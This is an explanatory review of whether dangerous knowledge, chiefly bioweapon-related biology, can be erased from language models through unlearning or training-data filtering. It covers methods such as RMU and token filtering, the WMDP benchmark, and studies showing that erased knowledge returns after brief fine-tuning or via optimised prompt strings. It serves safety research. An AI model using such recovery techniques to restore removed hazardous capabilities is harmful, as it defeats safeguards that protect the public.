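# Can a dangerous capability be removed from an AI model if general competence lets it be rebuilt?

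## What removing a dangerous capability would mean

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of human writing, a small part of which is dangerous. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Many safeguards target a model's behaviour, either by training it to refuse or by putting a filter between it and the user. More radical methods target its knowledge. In machine unlearning, developers change a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows chosen knowledge. In data filtering, they remove the material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A model without the knowledge should be unable to reveal it,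 however skilfully someone words the request.

A model that can still do chemistry, write programs and reason through a problem may be able to rebuild a dangerous capability after a developer removes it, or a user may be able to rebuild it with the model's help. It is therefore unclear whether a developer can remove such a capability at all while leaving the model generally competent.

### How a model comes to know things

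A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight. During pre-training, the long first stage, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After weeks or months, the weights store broad information about the world. A shorter stage, post-training, then shapes how the model uses that information. One post-training technique is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model further.

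Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier studies, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Part of the reason is that a fact in a model has no specific location that developers can look up. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that model weights offer no equivalent to finding a record in a database and deleting it. The dependable way to remove a document's influence is to delete the document from the training data and train a new model from scratch, which often costs too much for today's largest models.

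Even a retrained model can surprise its makers, because it generalises from the data that remains. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted drawings of Mickey Mouse, yet the model draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse because it learned from personal photographs taken at places like Disney World. This arguably isn't a feat of reasoning, since Mickey Mouse already appeared in the photographs.

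 Still, the case shows how far a list of deleted files can be from a list of things the model can no longer produce.

### Silent, ignorant or unable

Suppose a restaurant sells its onion soup recipe to a rival and promises to stop serving the soup. It can tell the cook never to give the recipe out. It can also burn the recipe card, so that the cook, who never memorized the quantities, no longer knows how much wine goes in. The cook can still make the soup after either step, because someone who can brown onions, make stock and adjust a dish by taste will need only a few attempts before guests may not notice a difference. To leave the cook unable to make it, the restaurant would have to take away skills that half the menu requires.

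In suppression, a model stops outputting knowledge that its weights still store. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks this as the weakest form of unlearning, below weakening the knowledge inside the model. The strongest form is true forgetting, where neither the answers nor the internal states contain the information. The survey describes true forgetting in large models as an open challenge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why a model may still store information that its answers no longer reveal. Its analysis divides a model into a backbone, which produces internal states, and a decoder, which turns those states into words. Changes to the decoder can push the information visible in the answers close to zero, but the amount encoded in the internal states depends only on the backbone and stays above zero no matter how the decoder changes.

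Burning the card corresponds to a stricter idea, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that only this one should be called "machine unlearning". The training set D is split into the forget set F, whose influence the model should lose, and the retain set R, which is everything else. Because training involves chance, the same data can produce many slightly different models, each with some probability. Unlearning is exact when the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained on R alone, and approximate when the distance between the two distributions stays within a chosen tolerance.

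Under this definition, unlearning can succeed and still leave a dangerous capability in place. The definition compares the unlearned model with one that never saw F, which may still be able to do what F would have taught it. If so, a perfectly unlearned model can do it too. Yoon and colleagues accept this. They also insist that if F produced a skill that carries over to new problems, which they call a derived capability, and R alone would not have produced it, unlearning must remove that skill. Their example is a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions in mathematics. If, after unlearning, it refuses those particular problems but keeps its improved mathematics, the influence of the data is still there.

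A capability is what a model, or a person using it, can reliably get done. It can exist without a particular piece of knowledge, and having that knowledge doesn't guarantee it. A cook without the recipe card can still make the soup, while a guest who finds the card may ruin the soup because they lack practical know-how that nobody wrote down.

### Why data are easier to erase than skills

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* on the difference between knowledge and capabilities. They describe knowledge as typically localized, such as a specific fact or pattern. Capabilities, in their account, arise when many pieces of knowledge interact, sometimes across different fields, so they are spread through the model's weights. A harmful capability can arise from pieces that each look harmless.

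They rank removal tasks by how well a developer can trace what must be removed. The effect of particular training examples is the easiest to remove. General knowledge is harder because many documents may have contributed to it. Dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful uses, is harder still because its danger depends on the setting. For example, details of a software flaw help both the engineer who repairs it and the intruder who exploits it. Abilities that arise from a combination of basic skills, such as language understanding and reasoning, are the hardest to remove because no identifiable set of examples produced them.

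They conclude from this ranking that unlearning is most viable for privacy and legal compliance, where someone asks a company to delete specific data and the company can identify that data. For controlling capabilities, they recommend developing other approaches, with unlearning as one component among several. They also warn that erasure can damage safety, because a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them.

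The ranking is persuasive, but "tractable" is relative. Bogen and colleagues point out that removing even one known document may require a new training run. The difference between local facts and spread-out capabilities is also a matter of degree, because some capabilities depend on a single fact. For example, knowing the four-digit code to a bicycle lock lets a person open it without trying up to 10,000 combinations.

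A more serious gap is in the evidence. Barez and colleagues write that models may reconstruct an unlearned capability from the benign knowledge they kept, but their paper is a review and reports no experiment in which a model did so. In August 2026, more than a year and a half later, Casper and colleagues still listed as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that passed a filter.

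### The argument from competence

The objection to erasure appears in pieces across this literature. Assembled into one argument, it has five premises:

1. A dangerous capability consists mostly of parts that also have harmless uses.
2. Erasure that keeps a model useful leaves those parts in place.
3. A competent reasoner can recombine them.
4. What reasoning cannot supply, the model or its user can obtain in other ways.
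5. All this is cheap enough for the people whom the safeguard should stop.

Therefore, erasing the knowledge does not meaningfully limit the capability.

Bogen and colleagues concede that some material is harmful in itself and that developers may be able to leave it out. Much of what worries safety researchers, however, is not harmful in itself. They note that a school chemistry course already teaches enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, though a formula is not enough to produce one, and that a model ignorant of school chemistry would be a poor model. Still, the premise is only that the parts of a dangerous capability are mostly harmless. If the few harmful parts are indispensable and hard to obtain, someone who has only the harmless ones would struggle to rebuild the capability.

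*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), a short paper from Google DeepMind, illustrates why a useful model keeps the parts of an erased concept. It describes a hypothetical model that has elementary concepts, or "axioms", such as ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops, and compound concepts, or "theorems", built from them. A thing with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped thing that gallops is a zebra. Even if a developer erases "tiger" perfectly, "big" and "striped" have to stay, or the model loses "zebra" as well.

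After a model has unlearned tigers, a user can describe a big, striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. It does so through in-context learning, the ability of language models to take up a new task or concept from a description. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning fails to control what a model does, because a model trained without any data on tigers still has everything it needs to understand one. In their example, however, the user already knows what a tiger is and supplies the definition. A model that had to work out the missing concept itself would face a harder task, and the paper measures neither case. This difference matters for rebuilding, which means regaining a removed capability by combining the knowledge and skills that remain. Sometimes the model does this work, sometimes the user does, and often they would share it.

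When a model can't rebuild missing knowledge by recombining what it still has, it may be able to get that knowledge from outside. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them effectively when given a text containing the answer. A model with a search tool can fetch texts itself, but it is less clear whether it would search for the right ones. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models. Erased knowledge can also return through further training, which is called relearning. The argument that general competence lets a capability be rebuilt therefore requires only that each missing piece can be either worked out or obtained from outside. Erasure still works where a capability depends on a piece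 that people can neither work out nor easily get.

How easily erased knowledge can be restored depends heavily on access to the model. Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer has to rely on tamper resistance, meaning the amount of further training it takes to bring the knowledge back. Casper and colleagues estimate that even against a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether finding suitable training data is a real obstacle. The developer of a closed model can also monitor users and block requests, so it doesn't have to rely on erasure alone.

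### What would count as a limit

People who disagree about erasure may simply be reading the phrase "meaningfully limit" in the argument's conclusion differently. In the strongest sense, a safeguard limits a capability only if no amount of effort can get the result from the model. The first four premises are enough to refute the claim that a safeguard can do this, however hard the capability is to rebuild. Few specialists make that claim. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can only hope to make the work "sufficiently onerous". Bogen and colleagues compare a general-purpose model with a toaster, which poses no threat of weapon design but is good for little besides toast. Even the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which presented unlearning as a way to remove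 certain undesirable capabilities, said only that an unlearned model would ideally withstand attempts to extract the knowledge, unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, and *small* amounts of fine-tuning.

A safeguard can also limit a capability by making it take more time or resources to use, as with the bicycle lock whose owner has kept the digits secret. Whether that is enough depends on how easily the capability can be rebuilt and on who is trying. A delay that a well-funded laboratory would hardly notice might stop an amateur working alone.

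Finally, a safeguard can raise the skill that the capability requires. This sense is closest to the official concern. A since-rescinded United States executive order on AI, quoted by Bogen and colleagues, singled out models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction. Researchers study that barrier by measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes uplift studies as comparisons between users who have an AI system for a task and users who do not. A similar study of erasure would compare novices using the erased model with novices using the intact one.

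Removing instructions can stop an unskilled person while barely delaying a skilled one. A trained cook who loses a recipe can work it out again in an afternoon, but someone who can only follow instructions cannot make the dish. A language model complicates this because an unskilled user can draw on the model's skill. If the model has lost the dangerous instructions but is still generally competent, it may be able to rebuild them for that user.

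## How knowledge is erased from a model or kept out of it

The argument from competence is about how much erasure achieves once it succeeds, but erasing knowledge has proved hard in itself. Until recently, most methods that worked on a finished model hid knowledge more than they removed it, and the most robust results came from models that never learned the material.

### Forgetting and keeping in one formula

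During pre-training, a language model learns to predict each token of a text, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its error on a text, called the loss, adds up over the tokens:

loss = − Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so good predictions make the loss small. Each training step changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest way to make a model forget is gradient ascent, which changes the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting the dangerous text.

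It also tends to get worse at much else. Most of what helps a model predict a paper on viruses is ordinary grammar, vocabulary and biology, and nothing stops the loss from rising without limit. Unlearning methods therefore usually add a second aim, which is to leave the model unchanged on the retain set. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give the standard combination:

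total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The algorithm lowers the total loss, and the number α sets how much weight retaining knowledge gets relative to forgetting it. In gradient ascent, the forget loss is the negative of the ordinary loss on the forget set.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method from 2024 that later work still uses as a yardstick, interferes with the model's internal states instead of its predictions. A text passes through a model in layers, and at each layer the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activation. RMU picks one layer and uses these two terms:

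forget loss = average over forget texts of Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain texts of Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The activation of token t is h(t) in the model being modified and h₀(t) in a frozen copy of the original. The vector u is a random direction, c sets how far to push activations along it, and ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. The first term pushes the activations of all dangerous text towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive little usable information. The second term penalises any change from the original activations on ordinary text.

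RMU grew out of a method that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, called CUT. CUT used the difference between the model's activations when told that it was a novice at a topic and when told that it was an expert, rather than RMU's random direction. On a four-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%, CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But scores in introductory virology and computer security fell steeply, so CUT had also removed knowledge that a student or a network administrator would want.

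RMU has worked better on some models than on others. Atil and colleagues ran it on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and scored each one by multiplying its success at forgetting by the competence it kept. RMU raised Mistral's score from 0.28 to 0.40, changed Olmo's by 0.01, and left Llama's and Qwen's unchanged.

### Harmless questions about dangerous knowledge

Researchers need a test to find out whether erasure worked, but a public test on how to build weapons would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues therefore created the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that cost more than $200,000 to make. The questions fall between textbook knowledge and dangerous knowledge. They cover precursors or single components of hazardous knowledge, or closely related topics. Experts removed any question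 they thought sensitive, and two further specialists checked every question in biology and chemistry.

A proxy is useful only if removing the related knowledge it measures also removes the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues partly tested this with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one field and one method.

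WMDP measures knowledge, not capability. Li and colleagues point out that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps a weapon requires. They think a low score probably means the model lacks the knowledge to help. The test doesn't measure whether the model could work out the missing knowledge.

The scores also partly reflect test-taking skill. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They made two stricter versions of the test. One leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and the other makes the model judge each answer without seeing the others.

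### Erased knowledge that comes back

A model can do badly on an exam because knowledge was suppressed or because it was removed. To look for hidden knowledge, Li and colleagues trained simple detectors to read the right answers off the model's activations and ran an automated search for a prompt that would elicit them. The detectors did little better than chance, and the search still produced gibberish after seven hours.

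Relearning tests are more demanding. Researchers train an unlearned model a little further on text that does not contain the erased facts, and then ask about those facts again. If the model now answers correctly, the facts were still in the model, because the new text could not have supplied them. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for removing knowledge from models, argues that forgetting should be judged by how readily a model relearns as well as by how it performs now.

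By that standard, most methods did badly. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pre-training for every method they tested, as long as the unlearning had left the model good at other things. A model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on the WMDP biology questions, down from 64.4% before unlearning. Further training on only five examples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%.

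### Do the tests re-teach what they claim to recover?

Five harmless examples cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) think this conclusion is premature, because further training might teach a model something that raises its score without recovering any of the earlier knowledge.

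Feng and colleagues' main experiment used TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. They tested Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these authors. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of them and tested it on questions about the others. Its accuracy rose significantly, although facts about one invented author reveal nothing about another. The model had presumably learned patterns in how the questions were written. An unlearned model could improve for the same reason, so its improvement does not prove that it still held the facts.

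Feng and colleagues raise a similar doubt about prompts. In an earlier test, putting an optimised string of 100 tokens before each question raised an unlearned model's score to nearly 55% on fewer than 1,300 questions. They calculate that picking out that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits of information, and that a string of this length can carry about 1,500. The string could therefore have contained the answers, though the calculation doesn't show that it did. Scores also depended on the marking method. With such a string, a model scored 53.9% when it only had to favour the right letter, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out.

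A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues gives the objection some support. They trained models on false biology to make them more ignorant of the subject, but scores on questions about real biology often rose. The false text should not have taught the models true facts, and the researchers suspect that its resemblance to real biology helped the models exploit cues in the questions.

There is also good evidence on the other side. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) tests the objection with a control, applying the same further training to models that never learned the target facts. These models did not improve on three datasets, so the training text alone could not explain what the unlearned models recovered.

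Results that do not depend on multiple choice are also hard to explain as re-teaching. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then trained it on questions about the names of entirely different authors. The model then produced the erased names again. An answer counted only if it contained the exact full name, so an improved ability to pick the likeliest option is unlikely to explain the recovery.

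In the same experiments, similar sentence structure mattered more to relearning than a similar topic. *BLUR* (2025) had reported that even barely relevant text brings back some erased knowledge, and that text on a closer topic brings back more. But Yoon and colleagues noticed that the texts in that comparison differed in length, so the models had trained on some for more steps than on others. With equal training, most of the advantage of a close topic disappeared. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the erasure more durable.

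O'Brien and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, between models that had never seen the biology in question and a model that had learned it and then gone through circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles activations on dangerous text. They trained all of them further on general encyclopedia text. The test scores of the models that had never seen the biology did not change, while those of the other model quickly recovered. Since the text did not help the first group on the test, the knowledge the other model recovered must have been there already.

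Feng and colleagues are therefore right that a relearning score alone proves little, and some of the 62.4% may come from re-teaching. But their criticism does not overturn the general finding that knowledge erased after training often returns with a little more training. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the data, which gives both sides a common baseline.

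### Why erasure was shallow, and a repair

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearned knowledge can return because unlearning mostly damages parts of the model that other facts also use. For example, a model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the concept of a capital instead of that particular fact. When they made a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, it also unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Most of the change had affected parts of the model that the two facts share. Later training on almost any similar text repairs those parts, which also restores the fact about Paris.

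This suggests that erasure should avoid the shared parts. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) finds the directions in which a model's internal states vary most on the forget set. These mostly encode common words and broad topics, which the model also needs for harmless text. The method dampens changes along those directions, so the update mainly affects what is specific to the forget set. In tests on three models and five datasets, 4 to 40 times as much forgetting survived relearning as with the best of five older methods. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the probability of recalling erased biology facts was 0.017 after unlearning and only 0.033 after an attempt to restore them.

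So erasure after training is not always shallow, but the tests were small. The forget sets held between 250 and 894 texts, and the relearning sets were no larger. Nobody has yet shown that the method can remove a whole field of knowledge, or that it would withstand as much further training as researchers have used against filtered models.

### Never learning it

Data filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, so developers don't have to find it inside the model later. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data with the kind of biology covered by the WMDP benchmark filtered out.

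The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for specialist terms, using a list that a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier, a model trained to sort texts, identifies which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

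The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged. It discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pre-training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the same word list in the main phase but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. Both versions erred on the side of removing too much and must have discarded a good deal of harmless biology. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

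When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple choice they scored somewhat higher than circuit-broken models, even though they supposedly lacked the knowledge being tested, which may again reflect test-taking skill. The advantage of filtering appeared when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by training them on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this as models with safeguards added after training. Earlier studies had usually undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

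Filtering seems to work better for precise scientific facts than for toxic language, where it has not given models the same durable protection. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because such facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a model needs no rare information to be abusive.

### Filtering single words, and training against the rest

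Removing whole documents discards their harmless parts along with the dangerous ones, and it misses dangerous fragments in documents that look harmless overall. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scraps of French in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They either hid the unwanted tokens from the model or left them visible without training the model to predict them.

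The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. When both methods reduced biology knowledge by the same amount, filtering tokens removed more medical knowledge than filtering whole documents. The largest model trained with medical tokens hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams.

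The factor of 7,000 describes the model's initial lack of knowledge, but the advantage was much smaller under further training on medical text. The model with hidden tokens needed 13 times as many training tokens as an RMU model to catch up with the unfiltered one, and the model with filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add an active step to filtering. They also use medicine as the target, and they remove the most medical documents until these make up 20% of all tokens. They then put the most medical of the removed documents to use. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on these documents. In simplified form:

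new weights = old weights + c · η · ∇loss(F)

F is the set of medical documents, ∇loss(F) is the direction in weight space that raises the loss on them fastest, η is the size of an ordinary training step, and c is how much stronger the push against medicine is. Gradient ascent often damages a finished model. Here, ordinary training continues alongside it and keeps rebuilding the useful abilities, which may be why such a crude method works.

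Glarou and Jaggi then trained each model on articles from PubMed, a large medical database, and counted how many tokens it needed before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.03 billion parameters, the model trained on filtered data needed 0.10 million tokens. Adding RMU to filtering raised this to 0.15 million, and token-level filtering raised it to 0.23 million. DETER needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as filtering alone. This gap grew with model size, from a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters. General performance barely fell, though the model got somewhat worse at biology.

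2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pre-training data. Every method in the comparison eventually failed.

### Why filtering looks strong in one study and weak in another

Filtering withstood 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* but failed after 100,000 in *DETER*, a 3,000-fold difference. The two studies measured different things, so these figures are not directly comparable.

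| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Removed knowledge | Biology related to biological threats | Medicine |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
| Pre-training | 550 billion tokens | About 20 billion tokens |
| Measure | Answers to test questions | Loss on medical articles |
| Test of recovery | Scores during a fixed amount of further training | First point at which the loss matches the unfiltered model's |

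The measure probably explains much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style, abbreviations and stock phrases, well before it can answer a question about a particular virus. The threshold in *DETER* may also be easy to reach, because the unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, while the models that had to match it were trained on the kind of article used in the test. Rathi and Radford used a similar measure, and they too found document filtering only slightly more durable than RMU.

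The choice of domain may matter as well. Medicine is a broad field, and a model trained on text about biology and everyday health already has much of the knowledge it requires. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* cover specialist details that appear in few documents. Model size looks like a weaker explanation. In *DETER*, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering fell slightly as models got larger, from 0.13 million for the smallest to 0.10 million for the largest, though all of those models were well below 6.9 billion parameters.

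Filtering therefore has no single level of tamper resistance that holds across studies. A model may quickly become fluent in a field again but take far longer to regain its rarer facts. For dangerous knowledge, recovery of the rarer facts is probably the better measure, although nobody has measured both kinds of recovery on the same large model with the same material removed.

### What the best erasure achieves

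The strongest evidence so far suggests that a developer who filters the training data can produce a model that does no better than chance on strict questions about a narrow scientific topic but remains competent in unrelated subjects. Ordinary further training, such as adapting the model to a company's documents, does not bring the knowledge back. Someone who has the weights and enough suitable text can still teach it the topic.

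Some facts will always get past a filter, and the models in these experiments were far weaker than the best models of 2026. But it is reasonable to suppose that erasure can produce a model that really lacks the facts on a developer's list. That model could still read, calculate and draw conclusions from everything not on the list.

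## Erased facts that follow from the facts that remain

Some of the facts a developer wants to erase may follow from facts the developer leaves in place. Suppose a model has learned that Ana is Ben's mother, that Carl is Ana's husband and that Carl is Ben's father. If the developer erases only the last of these, the model can still make a good guess at it from the other two. This is the simplest case of rebuilding, since only one fact is missing and the reasoning takes one step. If competent models failed even here, the argument from competence would be much weaker.

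### When a conclusion is really gone

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define what it would take to erase such a fact. They write each fact as two objects and a relation, so that (Ben, father, Carl) means that Ben's father is Carl. An unlearning method "deeply unlearns" a fact k when

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

K is the set of facts the model knew before unlearning, and U is the set the method removed, so K \ U is what the model still knows. R is a list of rules for deriving one fact from others. Ω stands for the deductive closure, which is everything in K \ U plus everything that can be derived from it by applying the rules repeatedly. The symbol ∉ means "is not in", so the erased fact must be neither among the remaining facts nor derivable from them.

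In the family example, K contains the three facts about Ana, Ben and Carl. Let R contain one rule: if B's mother is A, and A's husband is C, then B's father is C. If a method removes only (Ben, father, Carl), that fact still follows from the other two by the rule, so it remains in the closure. Wu and colleagues call this superficial unlearning. To unlearn the fact deeply, the method must also remove either the fact that Ana is Ben's mother or the fact that Carl is her husband.

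The rule isn't quite reliable, because Carl may be Ben's stepfather. One of Wu and colleagues' own rules has the same weakness, since it counts all of a man's children as his wife's. In the real world, such rules yield some conclusions that are certain and others that are only likely. The definition also doesn't specify who does the reasoning, only that no complete set of premises remains for anyone to use.

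### The price in other facts

How much else a developer has to erase depends on how the derivations overlap. Here are two cases in which a model has three ways to work out that Carl is Ben's father:

| No premise in common | One premise in common |
|---|---|
| Ben's mother is Ana, and Ana's husband is Carl | Ben's mother is Ana, and Ana's husband is Carl |
| Ben's sister is Dora, and Dora's father is Carl | Ben's mother is Ana, and Carl's wife is Ana |
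| Ben's brother is Finn, and Finn's father is Carl | Ben's mother is Ana, who is also Dora's mother, and Dora's father is Carl |

To prevent the model from deriving the target, the developer must erase at least one premise from every derivation. In the left column, no single deletion breaks two derivations, so the developer must erase at least three facts besides the target. More deletions may be needed, because the model may be able to derive an erased premise from other facts. For example, if the developer erases "Dora's father is Carl" and "Ben's brother is Finn", but the model retains the fact that Dora and Finn are siblings, it can derive Dora's father from Finn's, and then Ben's from Dora's. In the right column, all three derivations depend on "Ben's mother is Ana", so erasing that fact along with the target is enough, as long as nothing else implies it.

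A conclusion with a hundred derivations can therefore take few deletions to erase if all of them need the same premise, while one with only a few derivations can take more. Wu and colleagues note that finding the best set of deletions can be NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves all large cases efficiently. They used a randomised search instead, and for more than half of their facts it found between 6 and 17 different sets that would each erase the fact without an unnecessary deletion.

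### Three ways to stop an inference

Let A and B be facts that a model should keep, and C an erased fact that follows from them. A model that knows A and B and reasons well can work out C. To prevent this, the developer can erase A or B too, make the model worse at reasoning, or preserve both facts and the model's general reasoning ability but stop it from combining A and B.

All three options have a drawback. Erasing A or B removes more than the developer intended. A model that reasons badly is of little use. A model that reasons properly about everything except one pair of facts would have to learn an arbitrary exception, but neural networks tend to learn simple, general patterns. If none of the options works, developers cannot freely choose which facts to remove from a model that reasons well.

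### Erasing a premise

Wu and colleagues tested how well existing methods remove premises along with their target. They invented a family network of 100 people, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They also wrote 48 rules for deriving family relationships from one another. They trained four models on the facts, then tried four methods of making each model deeply unlearn 55 of the family facts, one at a time.

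Each attempt got two scores, recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of the necessary deletions that the method made, measured against the sufficient set it came closest to completing. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept. No method reached 80% on both. The best result came from gradient ascent on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, where the model kept 77% of the other facts once the method had made at least 80% of the necessary deletions. Even 80% recall does not guarantee that the fact is gone, because the model can still derive it if all the premises of a single derivation remain.

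This is only weak evidence that erasing premises does too much damage, because the accuracy score excludes the facts that had to be erased. A perfect method would score 100%, so the 23% that Llama 2 lost was all unnecessary. The necessary losses were much smaller. Wu and colleagues report that erasing a single target could require deleting more than ten of the 700 facts the models had learned. The methods also trained only on the target, with no information about which premises mattered, so they removed premises through spillover. Spillover may also explain why gradient ascent on the two Llama models preserved more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts, which resemble the target more closely.

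So the experiment shows that the methods of 2024 were imprecise, but gives less evidence about how much a precise method would have to erase. It also predates the more selective methods of Sondej and colleagues. The value of the erased premises may matter more in practice than their number. Erasing a piece of school chemistry because something dangerous follows from it would affect many more users than erasing the name of Ben's mother.

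### Weakening the reasoning

Unlearning can damage a model's general reasoning. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, ran six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and measured general reasoning before and after. They scored forgetting as the proportional drop in accuracy on questions that depend on the erased facts. In their tests of Llama 3.1 on facts from Wikidata, a public database, the method with the highest forgetting score reached 93.0% but left the model with only 49.9% of its original reasoning score. Another method, RMU, preserved 99.2% of the reasoning score but removed little of the knowledge.

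*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text, and also found that all the methods that change the weights reduced general reasoning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* found less damage to reasoning. The researchers used five methods, in several versions, to erase 200 encyclopedia facts from each of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Scores on a broad reasoning test never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points, even when the model had stopped affirming most of the erased facts.

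The damage in that experiment was mainly to facts close to the erased ones. After one of the most thorough erasures, the model changed its answers to about 85% of the questions about neighbouring facts. The loss of general reasoning therefore seems to be a fault of particular methods, at least when developers erase a few hundred facts. It is less clear whether they can still avoid that loss when they erase a whole field.

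### Blocking one inference

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) try to remove a fact from a model without damaging related facts. Their method lowers the probability of the target answer while training the model to keep its answers on up to ten closely related facts. After unlearning, the models' answers to direct and multi-step questions had almost no overlap with the correct ones. On other facts about the same subjects, Llama 3 scored 0.698 out of 1, down slightly from 0.728. But the models still leaked erased facts when questions ran backwards, from the answer to the subject. On these questions, forgetting reached only 0.725 for Llama 3 and 0.562 for Mistral, where 1 would mean no overlap with the correct answer.

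These are good results, but they don't quite show that a model can keep A and B and be unable to reach C. Dahal and colleagues chose retained facts for their test that didn't lead to the target through any chain of up to three links. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the models failed the multi-step questions because they no longer combined the premises or had lost some of them.

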